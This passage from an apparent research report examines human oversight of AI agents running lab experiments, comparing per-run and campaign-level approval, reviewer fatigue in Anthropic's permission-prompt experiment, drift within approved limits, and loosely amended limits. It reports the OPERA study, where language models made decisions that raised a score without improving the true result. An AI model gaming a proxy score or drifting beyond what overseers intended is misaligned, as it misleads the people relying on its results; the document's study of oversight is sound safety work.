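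A reviewer could have stopped the 60% mixture by checking the arithmetic. The later suggestions were ordinary mixtures of ethanol and detergent, and the fault was in the results used to generate them. The experimentalist found the shifted light, while the agent found the scoring fault when it reviewed the results and proposed treating failed measurements as missing. After the operator approved the change, the remaining five runs chosen by the optimizer finished without failure.

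A newer model still made a mistake that distorted the whole series, but it also diagnosed the mistake, which GPT-5.1 often failed to do with its own mistakes in Liverpool. Access to the raw data seems to matter a lot for diagnosis. In the flow-reactor campaign, one reaction returned a yield of exactly zero, although the software had marked the analysis as passing. When the operator asked the agent to investigate, it retrieved the raw spectrum, found only background where the product should have appeared, and concluded that the zero was probably real. The Liverpool model could not have investigated the saturated detector in the same way, because nobody had given it the chromatograms.

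Duplicates also still occur, as the refused requests on the Toronto plate show. Some developers are working on the more general problem. In *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference*, Guo, Zou and colleagues describe an agent designed to detect when its own tools or assumptions are failing. They tested it with chemists on a battery material. If it works reliably, it would catch some of the mistakes that per-run review is worst at catching.

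### Did the chemists do better, and did monitoring help?

The Liverpool researchers made the best recipe from each version of Phase 3 another 15 times:

| Who found the recipe | Hydrogen (micromoles per hour, mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Chemists (3a) | 126 ± 8 |
| Model (3b1 and 3b2, same recipe) | 117 ± 17 |
| Model, monitored (3c) | 103 ± 15 |

The chemists' recipe ranked first and was the most consistent. The gap between 126 and 117 is a bit under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap between 126 and 103 is over five standard errors, which is hard to explain as measurement noise.

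The chemists put almost 35 person-hours of thought into designing their own experiments and did not approve or reject the model's proposals, so their work is not an argument for per-run approval. To compare approval regimes, the laboratory would have needed to run two campaigns with the same model proposing recipes, and let a person refuse recipes in only one of them.

Phase 3c comes closest to having a person review every run, and it produced the weakest recipe, but the monitoring was limited. A person restarted the batch when the model's analysis failed, which happened in batches 28, 31, 32 and 33. The researchers didn't tell the model about the change they had seen in the mixtures with SDS because they wanted a fair comparison with the chemists.

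Within those limits, the monitoring may have worked. The log lists no forgotten recipe in Phase 3c, and the model's count of remaining batches was still correct at batch 30. But a campaign without obvious errors can still search in the wrong place. The run gives no sign that monitoring improved the outcome, though with only one monitored run and a different prompt, the effect of monitoring can't be separated from chance or from the effect of the prompt.

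The chemists' advantage seems to have come largely from noticing what had not been tried. They first proposed testing SDS, which had worked so well with nanoCOF2, with the other three light absorbers. They also noted that eight of the powders had never been tested with the organic particles, and that no recipe had contained more than 1 milliliter of SDS. Their winning recipe used nanoCOF4 in place of nanoCOF2. In the 20 restarts from batch 24, only 2 of the model's 320 proposals contained that combination of ingredients.

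A reviewer could reasonably have approved all 320 of those recipes. Per-run approval lets a person refuse a run the agent proposes, but experiments the agent never proposes don't come up for approval.

Of the eight mistakes in the Liverpool log, a reviewer who compared each batch with its stated reason and with the previous batch could have caught three: the uneven comparison in batch 1, the repeated batch 13 and the wrong platinum amounts in the restarted batch 30. None of these was major, and catching the three major mistakes required checking a calculation or looking back over the results. Eight mistakes from one campaign are too few to make the proportions reliable, but the split makes sense. A badly chosen recipe wastes one vial, while being wrong about the platinum or the best recipe so far spoils batch after batch without making any single recipe look odd. For mistakes like these,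 checking the model's calculations before batch 1 and plotting all the results every few batches would probably help more than approving 912 recipes one at a time.

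## What does reviewing every run cost in time and attention?

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake slows a campaign down, because they can't approve runs overnight. In the 60-run example, with one vessel and one-hour runs, a reviewer available eight hours a day can approve about eight runs a day. The campaign then takes 7.5 working days, compared with 2.5 days if runs start without sign-off.

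The first figure assumes the reviewer answers immediately. If each answer takes half an hour on average, the 60 runs span 90 of the reviewer's working hours, or just over 11 working days, plus any weekends in between.

How much reviewing every run slows a campaign depends heavily on the length of a run. With 24-hour runs, a chemist can approve one every morning and the equipment never waits. With the five-minute runs of the food-coloring robot, a two-minute wait before each of the 48 runs would add over an hour and a half to a four-hour campaign. Cissé and colleagues note that optimizers that rely on frequent human input could become the slowest step in a laboratory that runs around the clock, particularly with fast experiments in small batches.

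The 2.5 days are also a best case. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials without people present. A jammed rack, spilled sample or empty container halts the work, and the robots can't always reset themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert, logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. If nobody responded to a jam for eight hours, the 60-run campaign would take 2.8 days, still far less than 7.5.

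### What larger batches cost the optimizer

Approving batches removes most of the waiting. With ten vessels working in parallel, all 60 runs fit into one working day.

With a single vessel, the laboratory can fit the batches around the reviewer's hours. The reviewer approves eight runs at 9 a.m. and another 16 at 5 p.m., which keep the vessel busy until the next morning. They do the same on the second day and approve the last 12 runs on the third morning:

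| Arrangement | Approvals | Times new results can inform a choice | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run approval | 60 | 59 | 7.5 working days |
| Batches of 8 by day and 16 overnight | 5 | 4 | 2.5 days |
| Campaign-level approval, one run at a time | 1 | 59 | 2.5 days |

The batch schedule is as fast as unattended running, but the software gets to learn from its results only four times. How much this hurts depends on the optimizer. Cissé and colleagues varied the batch size on their simulated catalyst problem, where the best possible mixture makes 28.37 micromoles of hydrogen per hour. They gave each method 150 experiments and repeated every campaign 20 times. The language model was o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI. The second column below shows how many approvals a laboratory would need if a person signed off every batch:

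| Batch size | Approvals needed | Runs in the opening phase | Model alone: average best result | Model alone: found the optimum | Bayesian optimization: average best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 50 | 26.2 | 9 of 20 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 26.3 | 12 of 20 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 15 | 26.6 | 13 of 20 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 150 | 30 | 27.0 | 15 of 20 | 19.1 |

The model working alone did best with a batch size of one, but the evidence that batch size mattered is weak. If it made no difference, a gap as large as 15 against 9 would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the averages differ by less than one standard error. For Bayesian optimization, the gap between batches of ten and single runs is over four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

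The researchers also changed the length of the opening phase, before the adaptive search began, so batch size may not explain the whole difference. Bayesian optimization began with 50 runs on random mixtures in the campaigns with batches of ten, but only 30 in the campaigns with single runs. The pattern also did not hold for every method. The hybrid of o3 and Bayesian optimization averaged 25.3 with batches of ten and 24.9 with single runs.

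For a fixed number of experiments, small batches seem to help or at least do little harm, but they also take the most time and attention to approve. A laboratory that requires a signature for every proposal therefore has a reason to use larger batches than would be best for the optimization. Campaign-level approval avoids this conflict because the software can choose one run at a time without a reviewer standing by.

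### How long does a person spend on each run?

The best record of human time comes from Yeow and colleagues, the Liverpool chemists who competed with the language model. They logged 34.65 person-hours for their ten batches between 23 March and 10 April 2026. Möller and colleagues, citing that work, put the model's reasoning time at about one hour and its experimental throughput at twice that of the chemists.

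The sources differ on how many experiments those hours covered. The caption of the Liverpool time log gives 320, while Möller and colleagues give 160. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because ten batches of 16 make 160, and the campaign's runs add up to the total of 912 only if the chemists did 160 of them. The chemists' written plans also support the lower figure, since the samples listed for the first six batches add up to 96, or 16 per batch.

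That makes about 13 minutes of human time per run, or three and a half hours per batch. The real figure could be higher, because the log adds up the hours listed for each activity without multiplying them by the number of people present. The total is correct if the "4" beside a discussion among four chemists means one hour each. If it means a four-hour meeting, and the other entries work the same way, the real total is about 87 person-hours.

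Either way, most of that time went into reading data and designing recipes, so it is not the cost of approval.

One entry comes closer. On 26 March, three of the chemists spent three hours turning hypotheses into batches, and then all four spent two hours reviewing the batches. If that review covered the 96 runs planned for the first six batches, the group spent an average of 75 seconds on each run. The chemists were checking their own recipes, though, and somebody else's would probably take longer.

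Sixty approvals would take an hour and a quarter at 75 seconds each, or 13 hours at 13 minutes each. Even 13 hours is small compared with the five extra days the campaign spends waiting. For a campaign like this one, per-run approval takes relatively little reading time, but somebody has to break off from other work once an hour for a week and a half.

### What people do with a stream of prompts

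Reviewing every run would be worth the time if people read what they approved. The best recent data on this come from coding agents, which write and run software on a person's computer and ask for permission before many commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

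Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a separate AI system judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic makes the coding agent and published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had little to lose, since the project was not theirs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

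Fatigue can't explain all the missed commands, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous ones even early on. Part of the reason may be automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without checking it properly. The experiment can't separate this from lack of interest, because no group reviewed the same commands believing that a person had written them.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. We can infer little from this figure alone, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. Hospital doctors similarly override many drug-safety alerts. They are often right to, because the alert doesn't apply to the patient, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss one that does.

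By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since people often just want something different, but the rejection rate suggests that they read plans and think about them.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of approval designs, offers a reason for the difference. It finds that plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, while the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The "0.5 mL" in Liverpool's platinum column had the same weakness.

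People who get tired of prompts also switch them off:

- In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said that they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. Three said that they read prompts carefully.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking.
- A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic.

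*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, similarly concludes that relying on users to approve an agent's actions can wear them out until they ignore warnings or grant too much permission.

The same could happen in a laboratory. Suppose a tired chemist sets the software to accept every proposal for the rest of the week. The campaign would then run unattended, as it would under campaign-level approval, but without anyone having decided what the limits should be.

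The approval record can also mislead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from interviews and other evidence from software practitioners that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Sixty approvals in a row are therefore poor evidence that an agent is ready for less supervision.

### Do these figures apply to laboratories?

The 13.6% should not be used as an estimate for chemists, who are likely to be more careful than paid testers. A reviewer in the 60-run campaign sees one proposal an hour, while a programmer may see dozens or hundreds a day. The chemist also has their own reagents at stake and will have to explain it if a week's work is ruined.

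Other differences suggest the opposite. Anyone who read the planted commands could see they were dangerous, but the worst mistakes in the Liverpool campaign were not visible in any single recipe. Some laboratories also produce a stream of prompts. The food-coloring robot would need approval 12 times an hour, so its reviewer would reach 50 prompts in a little over four hours.

The general pattern probably does carry over: people give little attention to frequent prompts that contain little information and are nearly always harmless. How little attention a chemist would give them is unknown, but a laboratory could find out fairly easily by slipping a few faulty proposals into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewer refuses. The software would be set to block these proposals whatever the reviewer decides.

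### Three chances to catch one fault

Per-run approval has one statistical advantage, because a fault that affects several runs gets reviewed several times. Suppose three runs share a fault, such as a wrong concentration for a stock solution, and the reviewer has probability q of catching it each time. Suppose also that the reviews are independent, so missing the fault once doesn't make the reviewer more likely to miss it again.

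The reviewer then refuses all three runs with probability q³, and notices the fault at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)³. The last column uses the testers' catch rate, purely as a pessimistic case:

| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all three runs | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| Notices at least once | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.35 |

If the reviewer refuses only the run they noticed and lets the campaign continue, the first row applies, and even a good reviewer lets at least one faulty run through about a quarter of the time. If they stop the campaign and correct the stock solution, the second row gives their chance of finding the fault, although runs they approved earlier have already gone ahead.

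Now compare this with one careful review before the campaign, which catches the fault with probability Q and so prevents all three runs. Against a run-by-run reviewer with q = 0.6 who stops everything at the first catch:

- To be as likely to find the fault at all, the campaign review needs Q = 0.94.
- To let through no more faulty runs on average, it needs only Q = 0.79. The run-by-run reviewer lets through 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064, or about 0.62 of the three runs, and the campaign review lets through 3(1 − Q).
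- If a single faulty run would already do the damage, only the first of the three reviews counts, and the campaign review is better whenever Q is above 0.6.

Assuming that reviews are independent overstates the benefit of per-run approval. A chemist who misses a mistake on Monday because they don't realize the bottle contains a platinum salt will probably miss it again on Tuesday. In the extreme case, a reviewer who misses the fault once always misses it, so three reviews are no more likely to catch it than one. With q = 0.6, the chance of noticing the fault at least once then falls from 0.94 to 0.6.

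Over a whole campaign, the chance of catching a shared fault depends heavily on whether the reviews are independent. If all 60 runs share a fault and each review has a 5% chance of catching it, independent reviews would find it 95% of the time, compared with 5% for fully dependent reviews.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the automatic check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). Some commands were apparently harder for both people and software to catch, so adding a second reviewer helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

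Nobody appears to have measured Q for a laboratory campaign, and it must vary with the kind of fault. A reviewer can check the concentration of a stock solution before run 1, but Q is zero for a mistake that the agent first makes at run 40, however careful the review.

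## How can a run stay within approved limits and still surprise the reviewers?

Even when no one makes a mistake, a campaign can drift, or gradually move toward conditions that the reviewers did not have in mind. The agent stays within every approved limit, yet by run 40 the laboratory is making mixtures that the reviewers never pictured. People can cause drift by changing the limits partway through, but it also happens when the limits stay fixed, because settings interact, searches move toward the edges of their ranges, conditions outside the table change, and optimizers can favor settings that score well only because of a measurement fault.

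### Two settings that are safe separately

In the 60-run example, the limits allow temperatures from 40 to 90 °C and concentrations from 0.5 to 2.0 mol/L. Suppose the reaction gives off heat. If none of that heat escapes, the mixture warms by the adiabatic temperature rise:

ΔT = (heat of reaction × concentration) / (density × heat capacity)

The numerator of the fraction is the heat that a liter of mixture releases, and the denominator is the heat needed to warm that liter by one degree. For example, if the heat of reaction is 200 kJ/mol and the denominator is 2 kJ per liter per kelvin, the mixture warms by 50 K at 0.5 mol/L and by 200 K at 2.0 mol/L. In this example, the mixture also decomposes at 260 °C, which in a closed vessel would release more heat and probably gas.

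| Starting temperature | Concentration | Final temperature if no heat escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 0.5 mol/L | 140 °C |
| 40 °C | 2.0 mol/L | 240 °C |
| 78 °C (run 23) | 1.6 mol/L | 238 °C |
| 90 °C | 2.0 mol/L | 290 °C |

A reviewer who checks the highest temperature with a dilute mixture, and then the highest concentration with a cool one, finds nothing above 260 °C. Only combinations at or near both maximums exceed 260 °C. They fill a triangle between 60 °C at 2.0 mol/L and 90 °C at 1.7 mol/L, which is 6% of the area the two ranges allow. If the agent picked its 60 runs at random, it would have about a 98% chance of choosing one of these combinations at least once.

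Per-run approval has an advantage here because the temperature and concentration appear in the same row. But the reviewer could instead calculate the final temperature once, before the campaign starts, using the approved maximums of 90 °C and 2.0 mol/L. The final temperature rises with both settings, so no other approved combination can produce a higher one.

The danger may not be apparent in the vial. A reaction makes heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface, and small vessels have far more surface for their volume. A 1,000-liter cube has a hundredth as much surface per milliliter as a 1-milliliter cube. Suppose the 2.0 mol/L mixture releases its heat evenly over an hour, and each square meter of wall loses 50 watts for every degree above the surroundings. The small cube warms by about 4 K and the large one by about 155 K.

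That comparison understates the danger in the large vessel in one way, because most reactions speed up as they warm and so release their heat faster, and overstates it in another, because a chemical plant would cool the vessel or add a reagent slowly. An agent could still run the hottest, most concentrated mixture in a vial many times without incident and then report it as the best recipe. The mixture would become dangerous when somebody made a large amount of it, and the approved limits in the example don't cover the size of the vessel.

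### What a real set of limits looks like

The Liverpool laboratory gave its language model a file called an experiment card. Yeow and colleagues published it in full, and it combines ranges for single ingredients with rules that apply to the whole recipe:

| Type of limit | What the card allowed |
|---|---|
| Each of 13 liquids | 0 to 5 mL, in steps of 0.25 mL |
| Each of 12 powders | 0 to 10 mg, in steps of 0.2 mg, but never exactly 0.2 mg |
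| All liquids together | At most 5 mL, so that they fit in the vial |
| All powders together | At most 10 mg |
| Light absorbers | At least one |
| Ingredients in use | At most 10 |
| Acid and base | Never both hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide |

The individual ranges restrict the mixtures very little, since a limit of 5 mL on each liquid only prevents any one liquid from overfilling the vial by itself. Alone, the ranges would allow about 150 quadrillion liquid mixtures. The rule on total volume cuts that to 573 million, or about one in 270 million. A reviewer who read only the list of ranges would badly misjudge what the model could do.

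Most of the joint rules reflect what the equipment can handle. The ban on mixing acid and base concerns chemistry, but it is presumably meant to prevent wasted runs, since both solutions are too dilute to release much heat when mixed. More importantly, people can write rules only for interactions they have thought of. The card had no rule for the detergent SDS's effect on the light-absorbing particles, which the chemists noticed only during the campaign.

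Snapp and Brown (2023), in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, describe the same difficulty after running more than 25,000 experiments over two years on a system that tests 3D-printed structures. They write that choosing the ends of each setting's range is often a judgment call, even when the settings are independent. When the settings depend on each other, the valid experiments can form a complicated shape rather than a box, and its boundary may be unknown at the start.

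### Why so many runs are near an edge

Call a run "near an edge" if at least one setting lies in the outer tenth of its range, at either end. Each setting has an 80% chance of avoiding this if the software picks evenly across the range. With d settings, the share of the search space near an edge is therefore 1 − 0.8^d:

| Number of settings | Share near at least one edge |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 6 | 74% |
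| 25 | 99.6% |

A reviewer who expects a typical run of the six-setting campaign to be moderate in every setting is considering only about a quarter of the conditions they approved.

Being near an edge is often harmless, though. In Liverpool every range started at zero, and no recipe could contain more than 10 of the 25 ingredients, so each recipe left out at least 15 ingredients and had those settings at their lower limit. The edges to worry about are those where something gets hotter, stronger or longer than anybody has tried.

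Bayesian optimization can make matters worse because it favors settings where its model is uncertain. The model is usually most uncertain at the edges of the search space, where points have neighbors on fewer sides. Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, measured the effect on a computed landscape with three settings. Corners made up 2.5% of the search space but received 60% of the first five runs after the starting set, while the interior made up 35% and received 2%.

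They then moved the best point around the landscape and compared the standard rule with three versions that gave the edges less weight:

| Where the best point was | Standard rule reached its neighborhood | Adjusted rules reached its neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| In a corner | 83% of campaigns | 17–33% |
| In the interior | 19% | 50–69% |

The bias helps when the answer is in a corner and hurts otherwise. Its size depends on how strongly the optimizer favors uncertainty. These figures come from a fairly exploratory setting, and the difference between the rules was negligible with little exploration.

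In the 60-run example, the six ranges have 64 corners, and 16 of them combine 90 °C with 2.0 mol/L. The heat calculation exceeds 260 °C for 25% of the corners, compared with 6% of runs chosen at random within the ranges. Wide limits are therefore a poor way to give the optimizer flexibility if the reviewer assumes it won't use the extremes.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, recommend a larger set of random starting runs. In one three-setting test, the optimizer needed 94 runs on average to find the best point if it began with one random run, 76 if it began with 16, and 81 if it began with 35. They also suggest optimizers that plan more than one run ahead, or Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible version of the results from the model and tries the best point in it. Thompson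 sampling was much less sensitive to the number of starting runs but needed more runs overall.
- Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations*, add artificial data that make the model expect results to get worse toward the edges. They point out that the bias isn't a problem if the best point may lie on an edge.
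- *BOCK* (2018) changes how the model measures the distance between settings, so that the edges attract fewer runs.

These remedies save runs, but they don't make a campaign safe. If the best yield really is at 90 °C and 2.0 mol/L, a good optimizer will still reach those conditions, and the remedies will help it do so in fewer runs.

The evidence also comes from computed functions and simulators, so it is unclear how strong the bias is in a chemistry laboratory. Even among computed tasks, the share of settings that an ordinary optimizer placed at a limit ranged from almost none on two tasks to more than half on four others (*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, 2025). A language model that picks runs itself may have the opposite bias, since the one in Liverpool stayed close to a few familiar recipes.

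### Conditions that are not in the table

An agent can repeat the same settings and get a different experiment. The survey *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the reasons: instruments drift, reagents age and differ between lots, and room conditions change. For assays, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) adds incubation time, evaporation from unsealed wells, the surfaces a liquid has touched, and a sample's position on the plate.

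Changes like these can make a limit ineffective even when no recorded value exceeds it. Suppose evaporation has made a stock solution 10% stronger than its label. The agent requests 1.7 mol/L at 80 °C, which by the earlier calculation would reach at most 250 °C. The vial actually contains 1.87 mol/L and could reach 267 °C. The software logs 1.7 mol/L, so every check passes, and a person approving that run individually would have seen the same number.

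The Liverpool records show how easily such a change can occur during a campaign. The researchers replaced their stock solutions every four days, or sooner if they ran out, so some runs used fresher solutions than others. They also made two lots of each organic light absorber, using the first in phase 1 and the second for everything after it. They shortened the illumination at the same point, so a difference between the phases could in principle come from either change. The researchers found similar light absorption and particle sizes in the two lots, so the change of lot is unlikely to explain any large difference.

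An optimizer is particularly vulnerable to slow drift in its measurements because its choices also change over time. It typically starts with runs spread across the search space and later concentrates on a promising area. If the instrument's readings drift upward, the later settings look better than they are, and the optimizer is even more likely to stay there. Running the same reference sample at regular intervals helps detect drift, because a change in its reading can't come from the recipe. The Liverpool software added control samples to every batch.

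### When the optimizer follows a fault in the measurement

Software that searches for the highest reading will also find readings that are high by chance. Suppose all 60 runs have a true yield of 70%, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest reading will be about 77% on average. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, warns that an optimizer whose model handles noise poorly may repeatedly select conditions that look promising only because of noise. It also notes that noise can be larger in some parts of the search space, for example if an oven holds high temperatures less steadily. Most of the misleadingly high readings would then come from the hot runs and could shift the campaign toward higher temperatures.

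Repeating the best runs, as the Liverpool researchers did, shows which high scores were luck, but it doesn't reveal a consistent measurement error. For example, if a by-product forms at high temperature and the instrument counts it as product, the hot runs will score well every time. An optimizer told to maximize the score will then make more and more by-product while following the approved objective exactly.

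The best measurement of how often something like this happens with language models comes from optics. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had four models adjust simulated optical experiments, such as shaping a beam of light or measuring an object's shape by projecting patterns onto it. The models could see a performance score but not the true result. The researchers counted every decision that raised the score without improving the true result, with a small tolerance for noise.

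When the models received only the score, between 23.6% and 39.0% of their decisions did this, depending on the task. When they also received separate physical checks, such as how much light fell outside the intended area, the figure fell to between 0.9% and 1.9%. The models had the same tools and budget in both conditions, so the extra information is almost certainly the reason.

These numbers don't show that the models were trying to cheat, because a model given only a score can't tell whether an increase reflects a real improvement. In part of the experiment, the researchers also instructed the models to prioritize an immediate increase in the score, which may have raised the failure rate. The models made these decisions in simulations. The researchers later transferred some of the chosen procedures to real instruments but did not measure this failure rate there.

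Is there a documented case from a physical laboratory? There are several near misses, but none that clearly fits:

- In Liverpool, the saturated hydrogen detector hid differences between good recipes, which is a different problem from rewarding bad ones.
- In the droplet campaign that Möller and colleagues ran, the scoring of failed measurements steered the search, but away from something real and not toward something false.
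- In a separate, purely computational search for dye-like molecules, the same researchers found that their agent had inherited the bias of the program that scored the candidates. This is closer, but no laboratory was involved.
- *MatOS* (2026) cites a 2026 correction to the study of the A-Lab in Berkeley, which concerned how the study identified its materials and whether they were new. Flawed analysis can clearly survive an autonomous campaign, but the correction is not evidence that the optimizer steered toward the flaw.

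A case may exist elsewhere, and this kind of fault is hard to notice from inside a campaign because a run that exploits it looks like a success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that "an unmeasured failure mode is invisible". Möller and colleagues set their flow reactor to stop after five zero yields in a row. This is a sensible guard against a broken instrument, but an instrument that reads too high would never trigger it.

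Approving every run would probably not help much here either, because the reviewer sees only the settings and a predicted yield based on the same faulty readings. A second kind of measurement on the best few runs, like the Toronto chemists' check against a pure sample of their dye, would be more useful.

### Three milliliters of ascorbic acid

The clearest example of a surprising run within approved limits is rather mild. In batch 23 of the Liverpool campaign, the model proposed a recipe with 3 mL of ascorbic acid solution and ran it four times. None of the 352 runs it had designed by then had used that much, and the best recipe so far had 2 mL. The proposal came with no explicit reason for the increase.

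The recipe broke no rule, since the card allowed up to 5 mL of ascorbic acid and the liquids together came to 4.5 mL. But it didn't fit well with the researchers' request to use that batch mainly for retesting good recipes. Yeow and colleagues noted the episode but considered the batches in this phase reasonable and did not list it as an error. They reported no harm, and harm seems very unlikely because 3 mL of the solution contains about a quarter of a gram of vitamin C.

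Whoever approved the card had approved this recipe, probably without thinking of it. A person reviewing each batch could have asked why the amount had gone up. Even though the amount was harmless, it seems wrong to me to approve it without a reason, because the reviewer then can't tell a deliberate test from a slip like the outdated platinum amounts.

But optimization is meant to find conditions that nobody foresaw. If a reviewer could list the best runs in advance, the laboratory wouldn't need a campaign. When the Liverpool chemists chose recipes themselves, they went well beyond familiar amounts. They noticed that no recipe had contained more than 2 mg of powder, although the card allowed 10 mg, so they tested 5 mg. They also kept raising the amount of platinum solution, from 0.5 mL in the best Phase 1 recipe to 1.5 mL in their seventh batch, 2.25 mL in the eighth and 2.5 mL in the ninth.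 A reviewer with the original recipe in mind would have seen this as drift, but the chemists' three best recipes, which they chose to retest at the end, contained between 1.5 and 2.0 mL.

The reply is right about surprise but doesn't address hazard, which depends on what the mixture does rather than on what the reviewer expected. Three milliliters of vitamin C solution was surprising but harmless. A run at 90 °C and 2.0 mol/L should surprise nobody, since both values appear in the approved limits, but it could be dangerous in a large vessel.

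A reviewer therefore needs to know only that the worst combination would still be acceptable, since nobody can foresee every run among a million combinations. For the heat calculation, that means checking one corner of the approved ranges. Checking corners can miss other hazards. Flammable vapor burns in air only between a lower and an upper concentration, so a range can be safe at both ends but not in the middle. Checking the table also can't reveal whether a stock solution has changed since somebody labeled it.

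The Liverpool error log records no accidents, and the problems that Möller and colleagues describe in their two physical campaigns were failed or misleading measurements. This is only weak reassurance. Liverpool used 5 mL vials of mostly dilute, watery mixtures, so little could go badly wrong. An accident may also well have happened without appearing in papers about successful campaigns. The overheating example, a calculation with invented numbers, shows that approved limits can contain a dangerous run, but not how often a real campaign would reach one.

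## Which changes to a campaign need a new approval?

Checking the worst combination before run 1 protects a campaign only while the limits, materials and methods stay the same. In all three projects below, people or the agent changed something after the work started. A laboratory that seeks a new approval after every change loses much of the benefit of campaign-level approval, but one that never does can end up running a campaign that nobody approved.

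### A higher limit 20 minutes after approval

About 20 minutes after approving the oxidant campaign in Toronto, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well on the plate and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. According to Liu and colleagues, the new limit went straight into the campaign record without a new approval card.

The increase turned out to be unnecessary. The laboratory had already injected 12 of the 28 wells before the campaign, so covering the plate took only 16 more injections. The agent used another four for repeats, bringing the total to 20.

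This is a gap, even though the researcher wanted the change and it did no harm, because the checks compare every submission with the stored record, and anyone who can write to that record can change what the checks enforce. With the limit at 30, the software would have treated a 21st injection as approved, although nobody had approved it on a card. If somebody had typed 300 instead of 30, no card would have shown the mistake. A different method or a longer list of wells could presumably have entered the record the same way.

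Besides changing a number, the request changed what the agent could decide. Before it, the agent could leave wells unmeasured once it had an answer. Afterwards, it could choose only the order of the wells and which ones to repeat. Anyone who later read the original card would misjudge how much freedom the agent had.

Drafting a second card would not have helped, because the software does not accept a second set of limits for the same experiment. The researcher could perhaps have abandoned the campaign and started another, but that would be a lot of work to add ten injections. Liu and colleagues list the lack of a way to make amendments as a limitation of their system.

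### Six rounds of protein synthesis

The changes were much larger in a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose robotic laboratory in Boston runs experiments sent to it through software. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The technique uses lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), a DNA template that encodes the protein, and a mixture of salts, sugars and other chemicals. The goal was to minimize the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein.

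GPT-5 designed plates with 78 recipes each, in four copies. Robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The project took six months, and people kept changing the conditions:

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed during or before the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately |
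| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Added reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Changed the DNA template and the lysate preparation, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and more data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Changed how the system selected among GPT-5's designs |

GPT-5 suggested so many new reagents in its notes that the researchers asked it to rank them. They bought the ones that were commercially available and added them for round 2 or 3. The agent's suggestions therefore expanded the search space only after a person had obtained the reagents, which was a kind of approval even if nobody called it that.

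The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which came from another group and cost $698 per gram. The 40% therefore doesn't measure how much the cost fell during the campaign. For the comparison, people made the new recipes by hand in 2-milliliter tubes, where the reactions get more oxygen than in the robots' plates.

It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to GPT-5's choices. Smith and colleagues credit the big improvement in round 3 to the new tools, data, template and lysate together. The laboratory's standard protocol also used less lysate and DNA than the published recipe, and these two ingredients make up over 90% of that recipe's cost. By a rough calculation from the preprint's figures, those smaller amounts account for $110 to $140 of the $276 fall. When several things change at once, repeating a few old recipes under the new conditions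 would help separate the effects.

#### What the schema checked, and who approved the rounds

Before any plate ran, software checked GPT-5's design against a schema, a fixed description of a valid plate. The check covered the layout, the standards and controls, the number of replicates, and whether each reagent was available and its volume was allowed. Some designs failed, so the researchers generated twice as many as they needed.

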